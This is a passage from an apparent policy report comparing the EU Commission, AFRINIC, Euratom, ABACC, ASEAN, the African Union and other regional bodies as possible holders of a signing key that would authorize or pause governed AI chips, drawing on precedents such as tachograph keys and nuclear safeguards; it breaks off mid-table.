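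Germany made a similar argument in the data protection case, saying that democracy required elected governments to supervise the authorities. The Court answered that an independent authority can still be accountable, because parliament can write its rules, appoint its leaders and demand reports, and judges can review what it does. Elected representatives then set the authority's purpose in advance without deciding individual cases.

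A chip law could divide the work in a similar way. Parliament and the Council would set the grounds for refusal, and a protected group of experts would decide whether the evidence met them. The experts might refuse on their own for one week, after which the commissioners would have to confirm the refusal in public or restart the chips. A panicked official could then halt the chips for only about a week, and commissioners would have to ignore a warning openly. Nobody has proposed this for chips, and commissioners could still end a justified pause after seven days.

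The record of reasons would be important in such a system, and the Commission has not always kept one when acting quickly. The Ombudsman found that it had fast-tracked several proposals, including one on companies' sustainability duties, without properly explaining or documenting why it had skipped the normal steps, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*. These cases did not involve AI, but a decision to refuse to sign would be made under much greater time pressure.

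### Would a separate agency help?

In June 2023, while negotiating the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent body with its own legal personality and a seat in Brussels. In the final compromise, Parliament and the member states left it inside the Commission.

A separate agency would solve some of the problems above. Its director could have a fixed term and legal protection from commissioners' instructions. The agency would not have to promote gigafactories or finance weapons, so it might meet even a strict version of Buterin's non-military condition. It could also publish its own conflict-of-interest rules and refuse advisers from companies that own or supply AI chips.

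A separate EU agency might, however, be more exposed to governments. Most EU agencies have a management board on which each member state has a seat, and the board usually appoints the director and approves the budget. The cybersecurity agency ENISA works this way. Moving the signing key out of the Commission could therefore give 27 governments more influence over it, unless the law kept the board out of decisions about signatures. The legal limits on agencies might also require the Commission to approve each refusal, which would return control to the commissioners over the decisions where independence matters most.

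Appointments can be political even where the law demands complete independence. Computer Weekly reports complaints that members of the European Parliament voted on candidates to lead an EU data protection watchdog by party group rather than individually, as they normally would. If the director served a single long term that could not be renewed, as members of the European Central Bank's executive board do, they would at least not need to please anyone to keep the job.

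Giving the job to an agency would do little to reduce foreign pressure. The United States could bar the agency's director from the country as easily as it barred Breton, and trade sanctions would hit European companies whichever European body had refused to sign. Those companies' governments would then put pressure on the agency through its budget or the law that created it. The director might hold out for several weeks, possibly long enough to deal with an immediate danger. But Buterin's pause would last much longer, and a determined majority of governments and members of Parliament could change the law in that time.

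## How have regional bodies done when others depended on their keys or controls?

Regional bodies have mostly been reliable at routine signing and inspection, but they have seldom had to refuse anyone, and none has had to decide whether a whole industry should stop. The closest precedents are systems for lorries, electronic contracts, Covid certificates, internet addresses and nuclear fuel, several of which the Commission runs or has run.

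In most of these systems, little happens at first if the signer stops signing. Lorries keep driving and internet traffic keeps flowing, whereas governed AI chips would stop within a week. A good record therefore suggests that a body can look after a key, but it is weaker evidence of how the body would cope when one missed signature could shut down data centres around the world.

### The root key for Europe's lorries

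Lorries and coaches in the EU carry a tachograph, a device that records driving time so that inspectors can check rest breaks. Drivers and their employers have reasons to falsify the record, so the device and the driver's personal card sign their data with secret keys.

The Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, runs the European Root Certification Authority so that inspectors can check that these keys are genuine. The root authority signs a certificate for each country's tachograph authority, which signs certificates for cards and devices. A Spanish inspector can follow the chain of certificates from a Polish driver's card back to the root, although the root has never signed anything about that driver.

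A country gets its certificate only after the Joint Research Centre has reviewed its security policy. In 2025 the centre approved a revised Dutch policy and declared itself "ready to provide services". It had checked the policy against texts including Bishop and Nordvik's *Digital Tachograph System European Root Policy*, which sets the rules for the first generation of digital tachographs. New lorries in the EU have had digital tachographs since 2006, so the Commission has about 20 years of experience with a key that a whole industry relies on.

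Some countries outside the EU rely on it too, because a United Nations agreement, the AETR, applies similar rules to international road transport. The Belarusian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Approval Certificate for Products* covers tachograph cards that a Minsk manufacturer submitted in November 2021. In January 2025, Ukraine went further by recognizing the Commission as the single root for the newer "smart" tachographs under the EU–Ukraine Joint Committee's *Decision No 2/2025 of the Joint Committee* (2025). In return, the Commission is legally required to supply the keys that Ukraine needs to issue cards.

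If the root stopped working for a week, hardly anyone would notice, because driver cards last up to five years and existing cards and devices would keep producing valid signatures. A failure lasting many months could delay new cards and devices, but it wouldn't stop a lorry that already had both.

The case closest to a refusal involved sanctions. Belarus and Russia are looking for an alternative to the European digital tachograph system because EU sanctions made it difficult to issue tachograph cards, according to Reform.news' *Belarus and Russia Working on an Alternative to the European System*. It is unclear whether the Joint Research Centre withheld certificates or the sanctions stopped suppliers from delivering parts. A Belarusian transport official said the two countries had worked on the problem for two years. They considered leaving the UN agreement and returning to record sheets,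 but Belarus thought this too risky. They would prefer a technical equivalent that does not depend on anyone else's digital signatures.

The EU has also opposed a change to the UN agreement because it expected the change to make rest times, which are meant to keep tired drivers off the road, much harder to enforce. Its official position, reproduced by EU Monitor, gives a second reason connected to a war, which is to "ensure the full effect of the EU sanctions regime".

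A device-independent signature would rule out this kind of selective pressure, but the two countries' response may still indicate how states would behave. They accepted the EU's root at first and began planning a replacement when it caused them trouble.

### A list the Commission signs every two weeks

In the EU, an electronic signature on a contract can have the same legal force as a handwritten one if a "qualified" company vouches for it. Article 22 of the EU's law on electronic identification, reproduced in *Trusted lists* (2014), requires each member state to publish a signed list of these companies. The Commission signs the List of Trusted Lists, which software uses to find and check the national lists.

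According to the European Commission's *EU Trusted Lists*, a company's service counts as qualified only if it appears on a national list. National authorities decide whether to remove a service, which takes away the legal benefits its customers paid for. The Commission publishes the information that member states send it, so it has little room to refuse a particular company.

The List of Trusted Lists is the closest the Commission comes to periodic signing. Issue 376 appeared on 5 January 2026, according to hlasobcanov.sk's *List of Trusted Lists*, a status page on a Slovak website. The Portuguese status page *Lista de Listas de Confiança (EU LOTL)* shows that the Commission had reached issue 394 by 10 September. That is 18 new issues in 248 days, or about one every two weeks. The department in charge of the Commission's own computer systems signs them, and no commissioner needs to be involved.

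Signing a chip authorization every week would roughly double that pace, which seems easy, but the Commission would have less room for delay. The September issue was valid until 10 March 2027, about six months, so the Commission could miss a dozen ordinary updates before the list expired. If each chip authorization lasted only a week, a single missed signature would let it lapse. Making each weekly signature valid for three weeks would allow for some missed signatures, but a soft pause could then take up to three weeks to begin.

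Even a properly signed list can fail if software cannot read it. In October 2025, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2164* (2025) changed the technical standard behind the lists. The European Commission warned users that software might no longer access or check the lists correctly unless it was upgraded. A contract can wait for a software update if its signature fails a check, but an AI chip that could not check its authorization would stop working in the meantime. The chip's designers would therefore have to settle on one signature format for its whole working life or provide a safe way to change it.

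The clearest exclusion from the system resulted from a political decision rather than misconduct. British providers lost their qualified status in the EU when the United Kingdom's transition out of the EU ended on 31 December 2020. The law determined this outcome, so the Commission did not have to judge whether the providers had become less trustworthy. A country can keep its own lists, and the European Commission's *TLSO Community* page offers software for lists outside the Commission's system.

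### The Covid certificate gateway

The Commission has also shown that it can set up a system of keys quickly. In March 2021 it proposed a common Covid certificate, a square barcode showing that its holder had been vaccinated, had tested negative or had recovered. The gateway connecting national systems was running by June.

National authorities signed the certificates with their own secret keys. Slides in the European Commission's *EU Digital COVID Certificate* (2021) show that the gateway passed the matching public keys between countries, so that a border guard's app could check a signature offline. The Commission therefore could not refuse a certificate to a particular traveller. It could only keep a non-EU country out of the system until it passed an evaluation and a technical test.

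By late 2021 the gateway connected 51 countries, 21 of them from outside the European Economic Area, and another 30 were in the process of joining, according to slides published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Eventually 51 non-EU countries and territories joined, and authorities issued more than two billion certificates, according to EU Monitor. The countries joined because membership made travel easier for their citizens. Attracting members to a chip scheme would be harder, because its main benefit would be protection from a disaster that might never happen.

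A gateway breakdown would have done little immediate harm, because apps had already stored the public keys they needed. They could have kept checking most certificates and would have missed only new keys.

The national signers had more trouble. In October 2021, certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler circulated online and passed the official checks. The EU said that people had misused access to the systems that issued certificates, and that nobody had stolen the secret keys. A chip signer would face the same danger, because an official with the right password could sign an improper authorization even if the key were locked in a vault.

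The gateway closed on 31 December 2023, and its successor at the World Health Organization (WHO) now connects more than 80 countries, according to the European Commission. The WHO had announced that it would build on the EU's system, according to EEAS's *Digital Health*. It uses the new network for other health documents besides Covid certificates, according to WHO technical documentation. This supports using regional signers, since a regional body built a working system that a global one then took over. A chip scheme might start the same way, with the EU running a key until a wider organization was ready.

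However, the WHO took on a very limited task. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said it would "only maintain a directory of the public keys", according to AFP's *WHO to seek global certificate system, inspired by EU's COVID pass* (2023). Governments may readily let an international body keep a directory because doing so gives it so little power over them.

### Five registries for internet addresses

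Five regional registries hand out the numerical addresses that every network on the internet needs. There is one for Africa, one for North America, one for the Asia-Pacific region, one for Latin America and the Caribbean, and one for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia. They are associations of network operators rather than of states, but they are the best example of regional bodies that each hold a key in one worldwide system.

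The keys help prevent traffic from going to the wrong place. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert other people's traffic. A registry therefore signs a certificate showing that a member holds certain addresses. The member then signs a statement naming the network that may announce them, and other networks can check announcements against these statements.

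Many networks reject an announcement that contradicts a statement. If there is no statement, networks normally accept the announcement, as they did before the certificates existed. If all of a registry's signatures expired, its region would usually be less protected but still connected, whereas a governed AI chip would stop working without a valid authorization.

The registries can also sign a statement that no network may announce a given address, which is close to a refusal. The African registry, AFRINIC, was implementing this in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. But its policy covers only addresses it has not given to anyone, so these statements protect unused addresses and do not disconnect members.

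After Russia's full-scale invasion in early 2022, Ukraine's government asked the RIPE NCC, the European internet registry in Amsterdam, to disconnect Russia by withdrawing the addresses of the registry's Russian members. The RIPE NCC declined, saying that political disputes should not affect people's means of communication. The refusal showed independence under great moral pressure. It also showed how strongly such bodies identify with keeping a service running, which would make it hard for them to act as a signer that sometimes has to stop a service.

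### The crisis at AFRINIC

AFRINIC is a non-profit company in Mauritius with about 2,500 members. Its crisis began with a dispute over addresses it had given to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company. Cloud Innovation received its first block in July 2013 and three more over the next three years, 6,291,456 addresses in all, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. That is about 30 times as many as AFRINIC gave to all its members in 2025. Cloud Innovation's addresses would be worth roughly $150 million at the open-market price of $25,000 for 1,024 addresses reported by Kroon (2025) in *AFRINIC*.

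In 2021 AFRINIC accused Cloud Innovation of breaking its service agreement and tried to take the addresses back. Cloud Innovation went to court and blocked the recovery. That July it obtained an order that locked AFRINIC out of its bank account, according to ISPA (2025), South Africa's association of internet service providers. Many more lawsuits followed. In May and June 2022, two court orders stopped a board election and left the board with too few members to make decisions, including appointing a chief executive. Other companies, one of them linked to Cloud Innovation, had brought those cases.

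On 12 September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver to run AFRINIC's affairs. The receiver was supposed to hold elections within six months, but further disputes delayed them. In February 2025 the court appointed a new receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, who opened voting in June. Dabee suspended the election on its last day after allegations that people had voted with forged powers of attorney, and annulled it two days later. ISPA's *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) describes a complicated procedure in which members needed notarized statements to vote online. The failed election cost $932,000.

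In July 2025 Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC, arguing that liquidation was the only way to protect the networks it serves. The prime minister of Mauritius responded by placing AFRINIC under a special status in company law. A second election, supervised by the country's electoral commissioner, succeeded on 12 September 2025 and cost $111,000. It gave AFRINIC a working board for the first time in more than three years.

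The crisis is not over. Dabee asked to be discharged as receiver in October 2025, but Cloud Innovation objected, according to AFRINIC, and he was still in the role in mid-November 2026. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that the two sides were then disputing whether the company belongs on AFRINIC's official register of members. In May 2026 the court allowed ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses worldwide, to join the dissolution case, according to CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived*. The case should return to court in February 2027, though CircleID reported in November that it had found no published order setting the date. AFRINIC will get a chief executive, the South African lawyer Mike Silber, on 1 January 2027. Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026) notes that the board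 needed the receiver's consent to appoint him.

### What kept working in Africa

AFRINIC's staff kept its most important services available more than 99.7% of the time in 2025, according to the annual report, which allows for up to about 26 hours of interruption over the year. The number of members using routing certificates rose from 720 to 844. Staff handled almost 41,000 support requests, about 95% of them within the promised 48 working hours. AFRINIC ended the year with $20.4 million in cash. The NRO, the joint organization of the five registries, had earlier credited the staff with keeping operations going. These figures come from AFRINIC and its partners, which have an interest in reassuring members, but they are consistent with Africa's networks having stayed online.

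Other work did stop. AFRINIC admitted no new members in the first five months of 2025. Kroon describes operators who had paid for approved addresses but could not get them, and others who had to rent addresses on the open market for about $450 a month per 1,024 addresses. AFRINIC held no public policy meeting for its members for more than three years, and finished proposals waited for a board to approve them.

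Staff could therefore continue any task that already had a procedure, while new commitments and policies waited for somebody with authority. In a chip scheme, staff would have a procedure for signing but would need authority to refuse. A regional signer in AFRINIC's position would probably have kept signing every week, so the world's chips would have kept running, but in an emergency it might have had to leave any refusal to the other signers.

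A chip signer would also attract richer opponents than Cloud Innovation. At around $30,000 each, the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre are worth about $3 billion, roughly 20 times the estimated value of Cloud Innovation's addresses. AFRINIC spent $878,000 on outside lawyers in 2025, and a company whose chips had stopped could spend that much in days.

AFRINIC was exposed to national courts because it is an ordinary company under one country's law. Organizations of states usually have immunity from such courts. For instance, nobody can seize the EU's property without permission from the Court of Justice. Treaty bodies such as the African Union have similar protection, so a creditor could not easily freeze their accounts. AFRINIC's troubles are therefore a strong argument against giving a signing key to a private association, but a much weaker one against giving it to a regional organization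 of governments.

The other registries could do little for AFRINIC, partly because their rules did not cover such a case. The founding document, from 2001, sets out how to recognize a new registry. A replacement under discussion in 2025 would add rules for keeping registries up to standard and for withdrawing recognition. A chip treaty would need such rules from the start, including who replaces a failed signer and how chips receive the new signer's public key.

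### Euratom and the ownership of nuclear fuel

The Commission's strongest controls over a strategic material come from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six countries founded in 1957. Euratom is legally separate from the EU but uses the same institutions. Under its treaty, the operators of civil nuclear plants declare what material they have and what they will use it for, and Commission inspectors check that none of it is diverted.

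The inspectors may enter any place and see any data or person they need for this work. If an operator resists, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order. When waiting would be dangerous, it can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The AI Act gives officials no comparable powers over the chips in a data centre.

The treaty lists the penalties in order of severity. The Commission can warn an operator, withdraw financial or technical help, put the business under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material, which could stop a plant. An appeal to the Court suspends a penalty automatically, though the Court can order the operator to comply at once.

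The Commission has used some of these powers. In 1990 it put a German fuel factory in Lingen under administration after uranium left for the United States unrecorded, and the Court upheld the decision in 1993. In 2006 it formally warned the operator of Sellafield, a British nuclear site, about its accounting. The Commission has therefore acted against large companies in a strategic industry, but only one site at a time, for a breach of known rules and after an investigation. A refusal to sign chip authorizations could not be targeted in this way.

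Euratom also formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil plants. Those who lawfully hold the material have an unlimited right to use and consume it, so Euratom's ownership makes little difference from day to day. When Britain left, ownership of most of the material in the country simply passed to those already entitled to use it. A chip treaty could similarly give a regional body legal title to the trusted hardware inside each chip. The body would then have a clearer right to inspect or remove the hardware, although title alone would not help if the chip's owner refused access.

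Euratom's safeguards don't cover defence. Its inspectors are not allowed to follow material into weapons production or military stores, so they have no control over France's nuclear arsenal. This exemption does little harm to nuclear safeguards because their purpose is to stop civil material from being secretly turned into weapons, and everyone already knows that France has weapons. Buterin's pause is meant to cover military AI as well, so the same exemption would weaken it far more.

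When governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom would mean Western European allies inspecting themselves. In 1973, Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons reached a compromise with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA checked their findings and could make its own measurements. If the EU certified European AI chips, the United States and China would probably ask for a similar arrangement.

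Euratom also benefited from getting these powers when Europe had almost no civil nuclear industry, so few companies had much to lose. AI chips already belong to some of the world's richest companies, which bought them without any such conditions.

### Two rivals inspecting each other

Argentina and Brazil solved the problem of self-inspection differently. Both had secretly developed ways to enrich uranium, and each worried about the other's intentions. In the late 1980s their presidents began visiting each other's sensitive nuclear sites. In 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to check that they did.

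Argentine inspectors examine Brazilian plants, and vice versa. They compare the operators' records with what they find and measure, much as Euratom's inspectors do. Each country has experts who know what to look for and a good reason to look carefully. A commission with two members from each country supervises the work, and the agency's top post alternates between an Argentine and a Brazilian.

ABACC cannot punish anyone. If its inspectors find a problem, the commission asks the country to correct it. After a serious breach, the other country may suspend or end the agreement and must inform the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The agency works because both governments want it to. Neither has yet withdrawn its support, so it is unclear what would happen if one did.

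Inspection also has limits at the most sensitive sites. In 2004 Brazil placed screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design, and argued with the IAEA over access for months. They settled on a method that let inspectors check the material going in and out without a full view of the machines. Owners of AI data centres would have similar secrets, and inspectors could count the chips and test the signature check without seeing the models running on the chips.

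ABACC is probably the most encouraging case for regional signers. Argentina and Brazil let in each other's inspectors years before they joined the global treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which both thought unfair because it let five powers keep their weapons. Neither had joined by 1991, and Brazil did so only in 1998. Outsiders gradually accepted the arrangement. The IAEA joined it through a four-way agreement in December 1991, and in 2011 the main group of nuclear exporters agreed to treat that agreement as an alternative to the stricter inspections it wanted from other buyers.

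A chip scheme could use neighbours in the same way. Rivals within a region could inspect one another's data centres through a regional attestation authority, a proposed body that would check whether governed chips comply with the rules. States that would turn away American or Chinese inspectors might accept this. The authority would also learn things that the AI Office now has to take on trust from companies.

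A signer could learn from such inspections how many chips a site has and whether they still work only as the signature allows, but would learn little about the danger in a given week. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month if the material is ready for use, and within a year if it would need further enrichment. These intervals make sense because turning the material into a weapon takes time. The owner of an AI data centre can switch its chips from drug research to training a dangerous model in minutes, without changing the number of chips an inspector would count.

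## Which regional bodies outside the EU could sign?

Regional bodies outside the EU could check AI chips long before they could sign authorizations for them. The African Union and ASEAN have AI plans but little power to bind governments or companies. The Andean Community, the Eurasian Economic Union and a trade bloc in eastern and southern Africa can bind governments or companies directly, but they do hardly any work on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has an AI treaty and keeps out of defence, so it is the most interesting candidate for Buterin's non-military seat.

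### A proposal from Brazil

The most direct proposal for involving regional bodies outside the EU is in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District. It calls for regional attestation authorities under existing organizations such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc.

The argument begins with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so downloading one is among the few ways they can have advanced AI under their own control. Gomes argues that restricting these models without offering an alternative would push people towards smuggled chips, unmonitored tools and foreign cloud services. It would be better to leave the models open and put the safeguards in the chips. But if only rich countries ran the checks, the rest of the world would get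 a system it "can use but cannot govern". The plan to prevent this has four parts:

1. Development banks, technology agreements between governments or special funds would pay for pilot programmes. These would put governed chips into health systems, farm advice services and schools, where the benefits are easiest to see and the political cost is lowest.
2. Regional attestation authorities would check compliance, handle disputes and adapt the standards to local rules.
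3. Compliance consortia, modelled on the regional internet registries, would pool experts and equipment so that small countries did not each have to build everything.
4. National institutions would learn to test models for dangerous behaviour, audit the chips' records and check that models in use stay within their certified limits.

AFRINIC went years without a working board, and the third part could run into similar trouble, at least if the consortia were private associations under one country's law.

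Checking compliance is a different job from holding a key that can stop chips. Suppose an attestation authority finds that someone has tampered with 40 of the 2,000 governed chips in a Nairobi data centre. It can report just those 40, but a signer using device-independent signatures can't single them out.

Gomes proposes something closer to signing, in which governed chips would regularly report their compliance to a licensing or oversight authority. A chip that missed a report would lose some abilities rather than shut down at once. Gomes does not specify whether the regional authorities would receive these reports. If they did, they would have some control over computing, but one device at a time, as with a chip licence. Gomes also wants several parties to approve any throttling of chips or withdrawal of licences, so no regional authority could do either alone.

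The two jobs also need different powers. An attestation authority has to get its inspectors into buildings, which requires the member state's cooperation. A signer can refuse to sign without sending inspectors, so even a body with no power over its members could serve as one. For a signer, it matters more who inside the organization may decide to refuse, and how quickly.

### ASEAN

ASEAN has 11 member states and the most complete set of AI documents of the three bodies Gomes names. Its secretary-general, Kao (2026), said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, delivered in Shanghai in July, that ASEAN adopted a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024, then a second guide, on generative AI, and a roadmap for responsible AI in 2025.

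ASEAN's most relevant project is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which it announced in a declaration on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network will be voluntary and non-binding. It will share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards. The declaration left ministers to settle the funding.

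Setting up the network has taken longer than planned. The US-ASEAN Business Council expected a headquarters in Malaysia in early 2026, with a secretariat and a governing council of senior officials. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports that the digital ministers endorsed the declaration that January and chose Kuala Lumpur for the secretariat. In July, Kao still promised only that ASEAN would formally establish the network "within this year". A delay of some months is normal for a new international office, but it means the network has no record to judge it by.

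ASEAN's newest commitment, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, is formally stronger because it is legally binding. ASEAN members signed it on 14 November 2026, and it covers AI as well as payments, data flows and cybersecurity. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) cites Singapore's trade ministry as saying that the agreement will take effect 180 days after the signing, in mid-May 2027. Nobody had published the text by 15 November, according to 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), so outsiders could not yet see what it requires on AI.

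The agreement lets members that are ready start a project while others join later. This suits a region where Singapore and Laos have very different digital infrastructure. But it would not work for a device-independent signature, because refusing to sign would stop the chips in both countries at once.

ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus under Article 20 of the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007). If members cannot agree, the question goes to the Summit of heads of state or government, which normally meets twice a year and also handles serious breaches and unresolved disputes. Under this rule, a body that referred each week's signature to its members would give each of them a veto, with the same risk of an accidental halt or a blocked pause as in the EU's Council.

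But Article 20 of the Charter does not affect voting rules in other ASEAN agreements, so a chip agreement could let a panel of experts decide by majority. All the members would have to accept that rule once, when they signed the agreement. They have already accepted a similar rule in the $240 billion emergency currency arrangement they run with China, Japan and South Korea. A two-thirds majority can approve a loan under that arrangement, although no country has ever asked for one.

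Money is a more immediate problem. ASEAN's secretariat has an annual operating budget of about $20 million and some 100 professional staff, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 6*. Their work ranges from trade to disaster relief. Members pay equal shares, which would be about $1.8 million each. This stops a rich member from buying influence through its dues but ties the budget to what the poorest will pay. Still, the secretariat is small mainly because its members want it to be, since tripling the budget would cost each government less than $4 million more a year.

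The Charter forbids the staff to take instructions from governments and forbids member states to try to influence them. The secretary-general has a single five-year term but serves "at the pleasure of" the heads of government, who could remove one for refusing to sign an authorization they wanted.

China's part in ASEAN's AI work could make the United States suspicious. ASEAN (2026) suggested in May that the safety network could support a China-ASEAN innovation centre by helping test whether AI models comply with rules. In November Malaysia called for closer cooperation with China on AI safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Working with China is sensible for its neighbours and does not put ASEAN under Chinese control. But if the tests came to depend on Chinese laboratories, the network would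 need other evidence to judge a Chinese model independently.

### The African Union

The African Union (AU) has 55 members and adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030 and aims to build skills, attract investment and reduce risks, according to *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. It is up to the member states to carry it out. In the foreword to the AU's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), the commissioner then responsible for infrastructure and energy urges them to speed up its "domestication", meaning its adoption into national policy.

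The AU itself mostly advises and brings people together. Its development agency and specialized institutions help governments write AI policies and organize meetings of regulators, according to the EU-Africa Chamber of Commerce's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation*. The article also reports that 22 of 35 interested countries were getting help with data policy. PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration* describes a 2025 policy meeting with participants from more than 40 countries.

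Forty-nine African countries endorsed a declaration on AI in Kigali in April 2025, according to The Point, a Gambian newspaper, but turning that political support into law could be slow. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, and it took nine years to get the 15 ratifications needed to bring it into force.

The AU acts very fast in one field, suspending countries after coups. Its Peace and Security Council, which has 15 member states, makes these decisions, and AU members have agreed to carry them out. It suspended Madagascar on 15 October 2025, the day after the army took power. The Council tries to reach consensus but can decide most matters by a two-thirds majority, so a single government cannot block them. A coup is much easier to recognize than a dangerous AI model, but the example shows that a large regional body can make a serious decision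 well within a week if it has a clear rule and a small group to apply it.

On 16 April 2026, that council adopted a communiqué on AI governance, peace and security, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AU could therefore use the council to make decisions about AI emergencies. But it would be an awkward choice for Buterin's non-military signer, since it also authorizes peacekeeping missions and other military operations.

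The African Union's budget is around $600 million a year, far larger than that of ASEAN's secretariat, but outside donors have usually supplied more than half of it. If the AU refused to sign an authorization, a donor that disliked the decision could cut its support without breaking any rule.

### Mercosur

Mercosur has the weakest case of the three. Its full members are Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, with Venezuela suspended. The 1994 Protocol of Ouro Preto gives it legal personality and makes its decisions binding on its members. But all members must agree to a decision, and many decisions take effect only after every country has written them into its own law, which has delayed some for years.

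Mercosur has no AI programme comparable to ASEAN's or the AU's, and its secretariat in Montevideo is small. Brazil has about three-quarters of the bloc's population, so outsiders might see a Mercosur signature as a Brazilian one. The bloc can still negotiate as a unit. It signed a trade agreement with the EU in January 2026, after talks that began in 1999.

South America's best foundation for an attestation authority is ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency of Argentina and Brazil, rather than Mercosur. ABACC's inspectors would need training in computer hardware, but training them would be easier than persuading countries to accept inspections by their neighbours, which Argentina and Brazil already do.

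### Three bodies that can bind

The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) has 21 members, including Egypt, Ethiopia and Kenya. Its competition authority, based in Malawi, reviews large mergers that affect more than one member and can fine companies directly. In 2023 it fined the Confederation of African Football and the broadcaster beIN $300,000 each over television rights. An AI company could easily afford a fine of that size, but few regional bodies outside Europe can fine companies.

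The COMESA Competition and Consumer Commission got its current name in December 2025, under new rules that also require companies to wait for its approval before completing a merger. It therefore has some experience with a system in which companies can't act until an official approves. However, it has months to examine a merger, and the delay affects only the companies involved.

The Andean Community of Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru has the most developed legal system of the eight. Its decisions normally apply in all four countries as soon as they appear in its official gazette. National judges ask its court in Quito how to interpret Andean law, most often in disputes about trademarks and patents, and the court can authorize trade sanctions against a member that disobeys. This system could support a duty to install the signature check, but members do not always comply with Andean law.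 In January 2026 Ecuador announced a 30% charge on goods from Colombia, and Colombia retaliated, although Andean law requires free trade between them.

The Eurasian Economic Commission comes closest to having power over hardware. It is the executive of the Eurasian Economic Union (Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia). Its product rules, including those for electronics, apply directly in all five countries, and it can fine companies that restrict competition across borders. Importers of devices that use encryption must normally register them with a national security authority, and the Commission publishes the common register. An AI chip that checked signatures would probably need to be on that register.

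Western governments would regard a signing key held by the Eurasian Economic Commission in Moscow as a Russian key, even though the Commission has experienced regulators. Russia pays about 85% of the budget. A government that objects to a decision can also refer it to the deputy prime ministers and then to the prime ministers. The Commission does have about 1,000 staff, and Kazakhstan, which chairs the union's bodies in 2026, has made AI one of its priorities.

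### The Gulf and Strasbourg

The members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They fund the secretariat in Riyadh equally, and their heads of state must agree unanimously on important decisions. A related organization writes Gulf product standards, which could help get the authorization check into imported chips.

GCC members mostly act separately on AI. In November 2025 the United States allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, after each country had sought Washington's favor separately. The GCC also could not stop Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain from cutting off trade and travel with Qatar from 2017 to 2021. A joint signature from its members would be hard to trust if such a dispute could happen again.

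The Council of Europe has 46 members, including the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It expelled Russia in March 2022. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. The EU, the United States and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

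The convention requires parties to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, though each government decides that for itself. This is the closest any of these eight bodies has come to the idea of a pause. The parties meet to discuss how the treaty is working, but they cannot punish a member or stop a system. Each government can either apply the treaty's duties to private companies or take other measures to deal with them.

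The Council has an unusual advantage for Buterin's scheme because its founding statute excludes national defence from its work, which satisfies even a strict reading of "non-military". But withholding a device-independent signature would also stop armies' governed chips, so a government could later argue that the same exclusion gave the Council no right to accept the task. The Council's AI convention also excludes defence and, like the AI Act, most research on unreleased systems. It does not require governments to cover their national security work.

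The Council of Europe also has some experience with emergencies. Its European Court of Human Rights can order a government to delay an action while the Court considers a case. In June 2022, such an order helped to ground a flight taking asylum seekers from Britain to Rwanda on the evening it was due to leave. The judges were used to assessing possible harm to individuals, but they would need outside experts to judge an AI model. A signer would probably have to be a new office, separate from the Court.

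### Plans in one place, powers in another

None of the eight bodies appears to have a team that tests frontier AI models, so the staff entries below describe their main kinds of expertise.

| Body | Legal personality | Power to bind members or firms | AI mandate | Technical staff | Budget | Dominant member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Yes | Some decisions bind members; little power over firms | Strategy for 2025–2030; 2026 communiqué | Policy advisers | About $600 million, much of it from donors | None |
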